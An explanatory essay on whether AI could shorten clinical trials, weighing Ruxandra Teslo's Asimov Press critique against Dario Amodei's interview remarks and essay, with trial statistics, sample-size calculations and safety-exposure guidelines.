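# The Asimov Press reply to Dario Amodei on AI and the length of clinical trials

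## What are clinical trials, and what is the dispute about?

A clinical trial is an experiment that tests a treatment in people. Regulators in most countries let a company sell a new drug only after trials have shown that it works and that its harms are acceptable. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both permits trials and approves drugs. Trials take up most of the time it takes to develop a drug. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 14 years from the first idea for a treatment to its launch, including 8 to 10 years between the first dose in a person and approval.

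Whether artificial intelligence will shorten those years is disputed. In February 2026, the online publisher Asimov Press published Ruxandra Teslo's article *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which answers a remark that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Teslo takes the remark to mean that AI-designed drugs could shorten trials to about a year. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics from Cambridge, is a fellow at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which aims to make trials cheaper and more numerous. Both have a stake in the question, since Teslo campaigns to reform trials and Amodei's company sells AI.

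In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, a companion essay for the same publisher, Teslo writes that she became interested in trials because she was puzzled that drug development has become less productive while basic science has made great advances. Her main evidence is that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has roughly doubled every nine years since the 1950s. The biotechnologist Jack Scannell described this trend in 2012, and it is known as "Eroom's law" (Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards).

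### From the laboratory to the first dose

Suppose chemists want to develop a tablet for heart disease. They look for a molecule that acts on some part of the body they believe drives the illness, then test it in cells and animals to see whether it does anything useful and at what dose it becomes poisonous. Around 4 in 100 programmes at this preclinical stage end in a licensed drug, according to the modelling study *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*. If about one in ten drugs tested in people is eventually licensed, then about six in ten programmes stop before human testing.

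Those that continue do so largely because of animal results, which are an imperfect guide. In *Need for NAMs* (NAMs are "new approach methodologies", meaning tests without animals), Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that animal studies reveal only 19 percent of the serious side effects that later appear in humans. Several of them disclose that they belong to organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it. But Teslo, who has no such stake, also thinks that most animal results don't carry over to people.

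Before testing the tablet in people, the company behind it (the sponsor) must file an Investigational New Drug application, or IND, with the FDA. The application contains the animal data, manufacturing details and the protocol, which is the plan for who may take part, what dose they receive and what the doctors will measure. FDA reviewers have 30 days to let the trial begin or to impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops it, according to *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research. Holds are rare. A separate ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, must also approve the protocol.

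### The three phases

Testing in people normally runs through three phases of growing size. The FDA's guide gives the usual number of participants and length of a study. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses measured lengths from 90,366 trials in a commercial database. For most purposes, it counts the months from a trial's start to the date when the trial had the data for its main outcome. The newest detailed success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline that covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease, and it passes a phase when its sponsor moves it on to the next, so a pass reflects a business decision as well as a scientific result.

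| Phase | Participants (FDA) | Usual length (FDA) | Median length of one trial (Cho and colleagues) | Programmes that pass (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | 7.5 months | 47.3% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 23.3 months | 28.0% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 22.5 months | 55.0% |

In Phase I, doctors look for doses that people can tolerate, watch for immediate side effects and measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The heart tablet would probably go to healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs go to cancer patients from the start, and the trials take far longer. Cho and colleagues found that Phase I trials took a mean of 39.4 months in cancer, against 9.0 months in cardiovascular disease. Some sources give much higher success rates for this phase, such as the figure of about 70 percent in the FDA's guide, but these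 are out of date. In Chancellor's data, the Phase I rate fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23. He attributes the fall to companies that now enrol patients in Phase I, look for early signs of benefit and drop weak drugs sooner. If he is right, the decline is partly good news, because a failure in Phase I costs much less than a failure in Phase III.

Phase II brings in patients who have the disease. Researchers look for early signs of benefit and more side effects, and use the results to design the larger trials that follow. A few hundred patients are usually too few to prove that a drug works. A higher proportion of programmes end in Phase II than at any other stage. Phase II trials of cardiovascular drugs last a mean of 25.9 months.

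Phase III trials are the ones meant to support approval. Patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, and the trial must be large enough to tell a real benefit from chance and to reveal less common side effects. Most are nearer the bottom of the FDA's size range than the top. *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), an analysis of the main US trial registry, found that the typical company-run Phase III trial planned for 300 to 350 participants, a number that has barely changed since 2004. Mean length varies much more, from 14.8 months for vaccines to 30.5 months for cardiovascular drugs and 58.6 months for cancer drugs. The median Phase III trial is no longer than the median Phase II trial, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the mix of diseases, because slow cancer trials make up a larger share of Phase II and many cancer drugs never reach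 Phase III.

How long a trial takes depends in large part on what it has to measure. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that patients feel or that determines whether they survive, such as a fracture, a stroke or death. For the heart tablet, it might be the number of heart attacks over several years. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement, such as bone density, that researchers use in place of a clinical endpoint because they think it predicts that outcome. Blood pressure could be the surrogate endpoint for the heart tablet if regulators accept the evidence linking it to heart attacks.

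After Phase III, the sponsor sends the whole record to the regulator in a marketing application. Regulators approved 91.8 percent of programmes at this step in Chancellor's data. In its guide, the FDA still tells sponsors that they need two large controlled trials, but it often accepts less. According to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, the mean number of trials behind an approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, and 69.4 percent of the products approved in 2024 needed only one trial.

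### How many drugs succeed?

Teslo puts the success rate of drugs entering trials at "only about ten percent". Chancellor's figures imply a lower rate of 6.7 percent. Of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I, about 473 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III, 73 reach an application and 67 win approval. The ten percent benchmark goes back to a 2014 paper that found 10.4 percent. Later updates gave 9.6 percent in 2016 and 7.9 percent in 2021, so by this count Teslo's number is about a decade out of date.

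Schuhmacher and colleagues count each active ingredient once and look only for its first approval, which gives a higher success rate. If a drug succeeded in arthritis and failed in two other diseases, they would record one success in one, whereas Chancellor would record one success in three programmes. They compared 2,092 ingredients that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022 with the 274 new drugs that the FDA approved for those companies in the same years. The average of the companies' rates was 14.3 percent, with AbbVie lowest at 8.1 and Amgen highest at 22.8. Pooling all the drugs, instead of averaging the companies, gives 13.1 percent. This method does not follow each drug through to approval or failure, so some of the approvals belong to drugs that entered trials before 2006, and some of the drugs tested late in the period had no time to succeed. Large, experienced companies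 may also do better than the start-ups that make up much of Citeline's database.

Ten percent lies between these two estimates and is a fair round number. Filipova and colleagues gathered failure rates from 25 publications and found that about 91 percent of drugs entering Phase I failed in the 2010s, almost the same as the 90 percent that failed in the 1960s, though the figure was about 80 percent in the 1980s. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry held steady in 2025. Success rates vary widely between fields. Chancellor gives 19.1 percent for blood diseases, 6.0 percent for cardiovascular disease and 4.7 percent for cancer.

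Nine drugs in ten fail, but not all of them fail because they don't work. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77 percent of failures to biology, meaning too little benefit, too much harm, or trouble with how the body handles the drug. They attribute the rest to commercial, strategic and undisclosed reasons. For example, a company may abandon a good cancer drug because several competing drugs that work the same way will reach the market first. Better drug design, whether by AI or by people, would do little to prevent such failures.

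### How long does it take?

The common figure of ten years in trials is accurate for the industry as a whole. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for drugs that finished development in 2025. IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and publishes yearly statistics on them. The median varies considerably from year to year. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an IQVIA executive gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, and notes that the 2025 figure matches a peak in 2022.

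Some groups of drugs move through clinical development faster. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 7.9 years from the start of Phase I to approval, based on only nine companies. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* covers 72 drugs for rare diseases that won US approval between 2020 and 2023. Their median time from first trial to marketing application was 7.2 years, not counting review. One of them, the cancer drug adagrasib, took 2.9 years.

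Ten years is the length of a whole programme, and a single trial can be much shorter. If the heart tablet went through one trial of average length in each phase, the three would take about 65 months, or five and a half years. The remaining time is spent on preparing the trials, additional trials, regulatory review and the gaps in which a sponsor studies one set of results and decides whether to pay for the next trial. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). This breakdown is only rough, because the trials that Cho and colleagues counted include many of drugs that failed and of drugs already on sale. An earlier analysis that they cite, of more than 17,000 trials, also put the median Phase III trial at 39 months in 2015, well above their own figure of 22.5.

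Even so, the difference between a trial and a programme matters a great deal for any forecast of "one year". Most Phase I trials already take less than a year, and a quarter of Phase III trials finish within 12.6 months. Completing the whole path from first dose to approval in a year would mean a tenfold reduction in time.

### What the article argues

Teslo argues that AI will not by itself make trials fast, however good the drugs it helps to design. She says a higher success rate does not shorten the trials needed to show that the drugs work. When the outcomes that matter take years to appear, the cost of waiting deters investors, even when promising drugs are available. AI models also need data from human bodies to design much better drugs, and only trials can supply it. In her view, the main limits on speed are regulation and the difficulty of coordinating everyone involved in a trial,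 which technology alone cannot fix.

Even so, Teslo is optimistic that AI will produce better drug candidates, and she thinks it can already help trials "at the margins" by drafting regulatory submissions, choosing trial sites, matching patients to studies and handling data.

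## Did Amodei say that trials would take one year?

The one-year figure in the interview that Teslo cites came from Patel, not Amodei. Patel offered it as a supposition while arguing about something else. But Amodei had used much the same figure in an essay sixteen months earlier, and his forecast for medicine depends on it, so most of Teslo's arguments still apply to his position.

### The exchange

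Teslo places the quotation in a discussion of whether trials will still hold back drug development in the age of AI. In her account, Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work, and Amodei replied that "clinical trials will be much faster … let's say, they will take one year."

Patel published a transcript with speaker labels, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in which both the wording and the subject are different. He and Amodei were discussing how much computing power Anthropic should buy. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying all the data centres it could, since it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei answered that revenue would lag behind the technology by an uncertain number of years. He said that companies must order data centres a year or two ahead, and that Anthropic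 would go bankrupt if it committed to a trillion dollars of computing a year and then earned only 800 billion.

Amodei's main example of this lag was medicine. He said that even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, somebody would still have to do the biology, manufacture the drug and take it through the regulatory process. He expected all this to go faster than anything the world had seen, but said that it "still has its limits".

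Patel was not persuaded. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real "country of geniuses", Amodei's phrase for the AI he expects. The geniuses could start their own companies if Moderna and others like it did not want to employ them. Patel began to ask what would happen if trials held those companies back, but interrupted himself to say that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that he had made exactly that point in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which said that trials would go much faster, "but not infinitely fast".

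Patel did not dispute this, but asked Amodei to suppose that the trials took a year and that revenue from the new drugs came only afterwards. He argued that the geniuses could work on AI research in the meantime, and that Anthropic would still have a use for the extra computers. Amodei responded only to the point about computers, asking whether a company would gain much more from a trillion dollars of computing a year than from 300 billion. Neither man mentioned the length of trials again.

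Teslo's quotation joins a paraphrase of Amodei to a paraphrase of Patel:

| Teslo's quotation | Closest words in Patel's transcript | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "clinical trials will be much faster" | "clinical trials are going to go much faster than we're used to" | Amodei |
| … | "but not infinitely fast" | Amodei |
| "let's say, they will take one year" | "suppose it takes a year for the clinical trials to work out" | Patel |

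Published transcripts often tidy up speech, but a machine transcript of the same interview, from the transcription company Cockatoo, has the same words at this point apart from a few stumbles. It does not contain "let's say, they will take one year" either. The mistake could have come from a transcript like this one, which does not label the speakers and runs Amodei's sentence and Patel's supposition together in one paragraph, as if one person had said both. It is not known whether Teslo used such a transcript. Even without labels, the rest of the passage shows that the supposition was Patel's, because the speaker goes on to tell his listener "you're an AI lab".

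Amodei did not object to Patel's figure of one year, but that is weak evidence that he agreed with it, because the argument about computers would have been the same if trials took three years. He gave no length for trials elsewhere in the interview. The closest he came was saying that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone.

The error reverses the two men's roles. In this part of the interview, Amodei was explaining why cures would take time, and Patel was pressing him to act as though they would come sooner. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz understood the exchange the same way. In his point-by-point commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he summarised this part as "Curing diseases might take years" and complained that the effects Amodei predicts are out of proportion to the abilities he expects AI to have.

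### The year in *Machines of Loving Grace*

The essay that Amodei mentioned to Patel, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), does contain a one-year figure. In it, he asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can carry out long tasks by itself, including directing laboratory experiments. He imagines millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

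Amodei starts with what such an AI could not do. Extra intelligence adds little where something else is scarce, just as hiring pilots adds little to an air force that has run out of planes. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data may not exist, and some systems are too complex to predict. He also lists constraints that people impose, including the legal requirements on clinical trials. So he had already considered Teslo's general point, that a lack of intelligence is rarely what holds progress back. He differs from her over how long the other limits will last, because he thinks AI will eventually find ways around many of them, for instance by helping to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

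Next he estimates how much AI could speed up biology. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that most of these discoveries are new tools or methods, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that scientists who were better at making connections would have realised this sooner, and that many such discoveries are still to be made. He guesses that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

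Amodei attributes "a lot (though by no means all!)" of the slowness of clinical trials to having to test drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects. Researchers need huge studies to distinguish such a small benefit from chance, and regulators then have to weigh it against the harm. He argues that regulators approve a drug more easily, and everything goes faster, when its effect size is large, meaning that patients do much better on it than on the comparison treatment. He cites the COVID vaccines as an example, although he thinks even those took too long. He writes of delays of "~1 year end-to-end for a drug" as part of this argument.

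Amodei's claim in the essay is narrower than the one Teslo attributes to him, because the year applies to drugs that work very well, not to trials in general. It is also more radical, because "end-to-end" must cover at least the whole path from first dose to approval, not just a single trial. Amodei also treats the year as a delay that his forecast allows for, not as an achievement.

Amodei's forecast could still hold if trials took two or three years instead of one, but not if today's timelines persisted. He assumes that researchers will need "a few tries" at each problem, learning from one drug before designing the next. If that means three tries, one after another, they would take three years at a year each, which fits easily into his window of five to ten years. At three years each they would take nine, which only just fits. At ten years each, the first try would use up the whole window.

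That calculation is a little unfair, since researchers can learn from a failed drug long before a full programme ends. But by the medians in the previous section, a typical Phase I trial and a typical Phase II trial together last about two and a half years. Three rounds of both would take nearly eight years, not counting Phase III.

Amodei also relies on "massive parallelization", in which researchers work on many diseases at once, so adding diseases does not lengthen the wait. That seems reasonable for computers and laboratories, but trials also need patients, doctors and hospitals, and a thousand simultaneous trials would compete for them. Teslo's complaints about recruitment and logistics apply more strongly to many trials at once than to any single trial.

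Amodei also hopes that AI will reduce the number of tries, by developing animal models, cell models or simulations that predict more accurately what a drug will do in people. He thinks this matters most for drugs against ageing, because ageing happens over decades. He guesses that these drugs may most need reliable biological markers of ageing, so that researchers can run trials quickly. Such markers would be surrogate endpoints, and Teslo also wants more and better ones.

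Amodei calls the essay's predictions guesses and writes that all of them could easily be wrong. He has done research in biology and neuroscience, but hopes a group of specialists will produce a better-informed version.

### Success rate and effect size

Teslo's main charge is that Amodei confuses the success rate of drugs with the speed of trials. The interview gives her some grounds. Patel had talked about trials that fail, which is a matter of success rate, and Amodei said he had made "exactly that point" and then talked about speed.

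Amodei instead blames slow trials on drugs that help patients only slightly, which a drug can do and still pass every trial. If AI raised the share of drugs winning approval from one in ten to nine in ten, but each new cancer drug still extended life by only two months, researchers would need trials as large and as long as today's to show the benefit, as Teslo argues. If the new drugs extended life by five years, trials could show the benefit with far fewer patients. Teslo's two variables don't account for this second case.

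She comes closer to the real disagreement in a footnote than in the charge of confusion. She notes there that researchers can stop a trial early when interim results show an overwhelming benefit, and that the drug may then also qualify for faster handling by the FDA, but adds that "this is not a general solution for long development cycles." That is true of today's drugs, few of which have such large effects, but Amodei's forecast is about a world in which many drugs do.

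One reader raised a related objection in the comments under the Asimov Press article, writing that Teslo has in mind today's tools for designing drug candidates, whereas Amodei means an AI at least as capable as the best researchers, which might invent much faster ways of testing drugs outside the body. Amodei's essay supports this reading. He says the most common misconception about his view is that he sees AI as merely a tool for analysing data, and he describes a "virtual biologist" that plans and directs the experiments. Even so, the reader thought trials of such an AI's drugs might take "a couple years", longer than Amodei's figure. Someone replied that "For some things, intelligence does not suffice." The exchange does not answer Teslo's argument about data, because a virtual biologist would also have to find out how human bodies respond, and for now only trials show that reliably.

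### A jam in the pipeline

Later in the same interview, Amodei raised a worry similar to Teslo's. Patel had asked whether a patchwork of state laws would deprive people of AI's benefits, giving the example of a Tennessee bill against training AI to provide emotional support. Amodei said that the drug approval process worried him more than laws about chatbots. He said AI would speed up drug discovery so much that the pipeline "will get jammed up". He wanted regulators to prepare for drugs whose safety and benefit would be obvious. He suggested that some of the current regulatory process might be unnecessary for such drugs, because it was designed for "an era of drugs that barely work".

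So Amodei does not believe that good drugs would reach patients quickly regardless of the rules. Teslo does not mention these remarks. The article's subtitle accurately calls it a critique of "a snippet" of the interview, but a reader who knows only the snippet would think Amodei and Teslo disagree more than they do.

Amodei and Teslo do disagree about where the delays occur. Amodei describes a backlog at approval, where too many good drugs arrive at once. Most of the obstacles Teslo describes come earlier, while a company is getting permission to start a trial, recruiting patients and waiting for outcomes. Faster FDA review of applications would not, by itself, shorten those earlier stages.

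They also differ in how worried they are. When Patel suggested that the benefits of AI were fragile, Amodei disagreed, at least for rich countries. He said regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and can make a lot of money. He supported faster FDA approval and was "a little worried" about delay, but he worried more that people in poor countries would miss out. Teslo is much less confident in markets. She argues that slow trials drive investors away from whole diseases, so some fields may have no excellent drug for the public to demand.

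### What has happened since

In June 2026, four months after publication, the article still included the quotation, without a correction. No reader who had commented by May had pointed out the error. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted a part of Teslo's article that gave her reasons but did not include the quotation. Amodei appears not to have replied.

Amodei returned to the subject of unkept promises on 15 August 2026, when he answered critics of his public messaging in what Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) called "rare social media remarks". According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), one of these critics, named Baker, held him responsible for turning the public against AI. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a long extract from the post, in which Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism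 of AI companies, including his own, concerns their failure so far to keep their "big promises" about helping the world. He added that most people now find it deceptive when a company says that AI will cure cancer, and that the only remedy is "actually curing cancer". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to do more in biology and medicine.

Amodei conceded a lack of results here, but he did not blame trials for it or withdraw the forecast in his essay. The five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, and he had said in the interview with Patel that it was "very clear" this had not happened yet. But he has chosen a demanding standard, because no company can show that it has cured a cancer without running a trial.

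### The claim to test

Amodei's claim is conditional. If powerful AI invents drugs that work far better than today's, one of those drugs could go from first dose to approval in about a year. Enough of them could do so at once for medicine to make many decades of progress in five to ten years.

Teslo points out that a higher success rate does not shorten trials, but this doesn't refute the claim, because Amodei's argument depends on larger effects. Her objections about the need for human data and the slowness of institutions are harder for him to answer. Some outcomes are also slow to appear, however good the treatment is. Even if a new drug prevented every fracture, researchers would have to wait for enough patients on the comparison treatment to break a bone.

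## Does a better drug need a shorter trial?

Statisticians have a simple formula for how many fractures, heart attacks or deaths researchers have to wait for, based on how well the drug works. The formula supports Teslo on success rates and Amodei on effect size. But it leaves out safety, which can take longer to establish than benefit for the most effective drugs.

### Why confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial

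Teslo is right that the length of a trial is "largely independent of how confident we are in the drug itself". A heart tablet that might prevent 30 percent of heart attacks needs the same trial whether its chance of working is 10 or 90 percent, because the trial must be large enough to detect that benefit if it exists. Her main example is osteoporosis, where drugs pass Phase III unusually often but the trials are among the largest and longest.

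A tablet that might prevent 70 percent of heart attacks could have a much smaller or much shorter trial, whatever its chance of working.

### Counting events

The statistical power of a trial of this kind depends on how many events, such as heart attacks, occur during it. If ten thousand patients enroll and none has a heart attack, the trial can't show whether the drug prevents them. Researchers express the drug's effect as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. A hazard ratio of 0.7 means the rate is 30 percent lower on the drug, and a ratio of 1 means there is no difference.

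The statistician David Schoenfeld published the standard formula in 1983. For a trial with two equal groups, it is:

d = 4 (z_α/2 + z_β)² / (ln HR)²

Here d is the total number of events in both groups, HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The two z values depend on how reliable the trial has to be. At 5 percent significance, z_α/2 is 1.96, so a useless drug would appear to make a difference one time in twenty. At 90 percent power, z_β is 1.28, so a drug with the assumed effect would pass the test nine times in ten.

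Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints*, a statistical tutorial, derives the formula from the fact that every event adds about the same amount of information. With equal groups, the standard error of the estimated ln HR is about 2/√d, where d is the number of events, so four times as many events halve the uncertainty. The estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For that to happen nine times in ten, the true effect has to lie another 1.28 standard errors out, or 3.24 in all. Setting ln HR (ignoring its minus sign) equal to 3.24 × 2/√d and solving for d gives 42 divided by the square of ln HR. The factor of 4 holds only for equal groups. The general version in CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* implies that a trial with two patients on the drug for every one on the comparison needs an eighth more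 events.

For a hazard ratio of 0.7, ln HR is −0.357 and its square is 0.127, so the trial needs about 330 events. On average, 136 of them would occur in the drug group and 194 in the comparison group. For a hazard ratio of 0.3, the square is 1.45 and the trial needs 29 events, about 7 in the drug group and 22 in the comparison group. A more lopsided split takes fewer events to distinguish from chance, just as a heavily weighted coin takes fewer tosses to detect than a slightly weighted one.

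To convert events into time, suppose 2 percent of untreated patients have an event each year. With a hazard ratio of 0.7, the rate on the drug is 1.4 percent and the average across the two groups is 1.7 percent. Dividing 330 events by 0.017 gives about 19,400 patient-years, where one patient-year is one patient followed for one year. With a hazard ratio of 0.3, the rate on the drug is 0.6 percent, the average is 1.3 percent, and the trial needs about 2,200 patient-years.

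| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patient-years | Length with 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,591 | 86,000 | 17 years |
| 0.7 | 330 | 19,400 | 3 years 11 months |
| 0.5 | 87 | 5,800 | 14 months |
| 0.3 | 29 | 2,200 | 5 months |

The last column assumes that everybody starts on the same day and nobody drops out. Real patients join gradually, which lengthens the wait. But the differences between the rows are large enough to remain after correcting for these assumptions, and they support Amodei's claim that much of the length of today's trials comes from small effects.

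Effects as small as the one in the first row are common. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* applies the formula to a trial modelled on HF-Action, a study of patients with heart failure, and assumes a hazard ratio of about 0.85 for death or a hospital stay. That trial would need 1,548 events for 90 percent power, which differs slightly from the table because the assumed ratio was just below 0.85. Fewer than 2,900 patients would be enough, because they were so ill that about 54 percent would have an event during up to four years of follow-up. The number of patients a trial needs therefore depends on how often events happen as well as on how many the drug prevents, and a drug designer can't change how often untreated patients fall ill.

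The formula is less reliable for very large effects because, as *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld's sample size formula* (2026) notes, its classical derivation measures the information in the data as if the drug had no effect. A hazard ratio of 0.3 would split the events unevenly between the two arms, and correcting for this raises the requirement from 29 events to about 41, or from 2,200 patient-years to 3,100. The same correction adds only about 3 percent for a hazard ratio of 0.7. A sponsor would be wise to plan on the higher number, but the stronger drug still needs less than a sixth of the patient-years that the weaker one does.

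A regulator that already had good reason to trust a drug might accept weaker evidence, which could shorten the trial, but only modestly. Relaxing the significance level from 5 to 10 percent reduces the number of events the trial needs by 18 percent, compared with 74 percent for improving the hazard ratio from 0.7 to 0.5.

Even a trial of a perfect drug needs some events, all of which would occur in the comparison group. If the drug did nothing, the chance of five events all occurring in the same group would be 1 in 16, which is too high to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. With six events, the chance is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, which meets it. If 2 percent of comparison patients have an event each year, six events take an average of 300 patient-years in that group, or 600 in the whole trial. A trial with 1,200 patients could record six events in about six months.

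### What a large effect cannot shorten

The formula assumes that the drug works equally well from the first day, but some drugs act slowly. A tablet that stops arteries from narrowing further may prevent few heart attacks in its first year. Following 22,000 patients for five weeks provides about as many patient-years as following 2,200 for a year, but if the drug takes six months to act, the larger trial will show no benefit.

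A benefit may also fade, and early results can't show how long it will last. One reader of the Asimov Press article imagined a miracle drug for a chronic disease that made every patient healthy "in every way you can measure" within a few months, and thought that nobody would then need 15 years of further studies. That is reasonable as far as the initial benefit goes. But osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, shrank tumours in 59 percent of patients in its early trials, according to AstraZeneca's *TAGRISSO™ (AZD9291) APPROVED BY THE US FDA* (2015). The responses lasted 12.4 months. A six-month trial could not have distinguished this drug from one that keeps tumours away for ten years.

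Finding side effects depends on how many people take the drug and for how long, and a larger benefit does not make harms appear sooner. If none of 100 patients has a given side effect, researchers can be about 95 percent sure that it affects no more than 3 percent of patients. With 1,500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.2 percent. Even trials with tens of thousands of people cannot detect a one-in-a-million complication, as Associated Press' *US regulators post positive review of Pfizer vaccine data* (2020) pointed out about the COVID vaccines.

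European, Japanese and American regulators have jointly agreed on a minimum amount of testing for drugs that people take for longer than six months against conditions that do not threaten life. Their guideline, ICH E1, which FDA published as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), calls for about 1,500 people in total to have taken the drug, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. The reasoning is that most side effects appear within the first few months, but a few appear later or get worse with time. Regulators do not expect trials to describe harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists the 1995 guideline as the current version.

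These numbers make a one-year path from first dose to approval almost impossible for such drugs. A US sponsor can usually apply with the six-month data, but must supply the twelve-month data before approval. Those patients must also have taken the drug at the dose intended for normal use, which the sponsor doesn't know until after early testing. A typical Phase I trial of seven and a half months plus twelve months of treatment takes about 20 months, not counting recruitment, analysis or the end of the review. The guideline does not legally bind the FDA, so the agency could accept less data, but it would then know less about late side effects.

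With an excellent drug, the wait is therefore mainly for evidence of safety rather than benefit. A trial could show a perfect drug's benefit with 300 patient-years of treatment, but 1,500 people would still need to take the drug, some of them for a year. Amodei's argument about drugs that barely work does not apply to safety testing.

How much a drug helps patients partly determines how much safety evidence regulators demand. ICH E1 calls for more patients when the benefit is small or uncertain, or when only a fraction of those treated will benefit. It does not cover life-threatening diseases, which is one reason the fastest programmes include so many cancer drugs.

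### When a good treatment already exists

The worked example compared the drug with no treatment. If a good treatment exists, doctors usually can't ethically withhold it for years from patients at risk of a heart attack or death, so the trial has to compare the new drug with the existing treatment.

Suppose the drug with a hazard ratio of 0.3 is now the standard treatment, and patients on it have events at 0.6 percent a year instead of 2 percent. A company then invents a drug that lowers the rate to 0.42 percent. The new drug would have a hazard ratio of 0.21 against no treatment, and that trial would need about 1,400 patient-years. But its hazard ratio against the standard treatment is 0.7, so the trial needs 330 events again. Because events are now rare in both groups, reaching that number takes about 65,000 patient-years, 29 times as many as the older drug's trial needed.

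Something like this happened in chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Before 2000, about 10 to 20 percent of patients on conventional chemotherapy survived for ten years. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-year survival rate of 83.3 percent among patients who started on the tablet imatinib in its main trial. Drug companies then developed stronger successors. One, dasatinib, is 300 times as potent as imatinib. After a year, it had cleared the cancer's characteristic chromosome from the bone marrow of 77 percent of patients, compared with 66 percent on imatinib. Yet none of these second-generation drugs improved overall survival as a first treatment, because imatinib had left little room for improvement and patients who did badly on it could switch to another drug.

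The successors still won approval because their sponsors measured how far the drugs suppressed the cancer rather than how long patients lived. Nilotinib brought 44 percent of patients to a very low level of the cancer gene within a year, twice the share on imatinib. Where no such early measurement exists, the first excellent drug for a disease could have a short trial, but a second would need a longer one unless it was much better than the first.

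### Stopping early

Sponsors choose the size of a trial before they know how well the drug works. If they plan for a modest benefit and the drug turns out to be excellent, they recruit more patients than they needed, which makes the trial longer. Stopping early recovers some of that time. An independent committee examines interim results at times set in the protocol, and can recommend ending the trial if the benefit is overwhelming. Each extra analysis adds to the risk of a false positive, so stopping early requires much stronger evidence than the final analysis does.

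A 5,000-patient trial planned around a hazard ratio of 0.7 would take almost four years to collect its 330 events. If the true hazard ratio is 0.3, the first 83 events would take about 15 months, and the estimated benefit would then typically be about five standard errors from zero, enough to meet even a strict stopping rule that required four. If the true ratio is 0.7, as planned, the estimate after 83 events would typically be less than two standard errors from zero, and the trial would continue.

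Teslo concedes in her footnote that trials can stop early, but this depends on how large the drug's effect is, not on how confident people were beforehand that it would work. A trial of a drug that is certain to work but has only a modest effect would still run to the end.

It also has a drawback, as the main imatinib trial, IRIS, showed. IRIS compared imatinib with the older drugs interferon and cytarabine. Imatinib was so much better that the investigators disclosed the results ahead of schedule, and most patients in the comparison group switched to it after a median of nine months. At ten years, survival in that group was 78.8 percent, close to the 83.3 percent in the imatinib group. Hochhaus and colleagues think the switching probably explains why the comparison group did so much better than earlier patients. Switching was good for the patients, but it prevented the trial from measuring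 how many years of life imatinib adds.

### The fastest programmes

The table shows how quickly some excellent products, the COVID vaccines and two cancer drugs, went from the first dose in a person to the first US authorisation or approval.

| Product | First human dose | First US decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 23 April 2020 | 11 December 2020 | 7½ months |
| Moderna vaccine | 16 March 2020 | December 2020 | 9 months |
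| Osimertinib | March 2013 | 13 November 2015 | 32 months |
| Imatinib | June 1998 | 10 May 2001 | 35 months |

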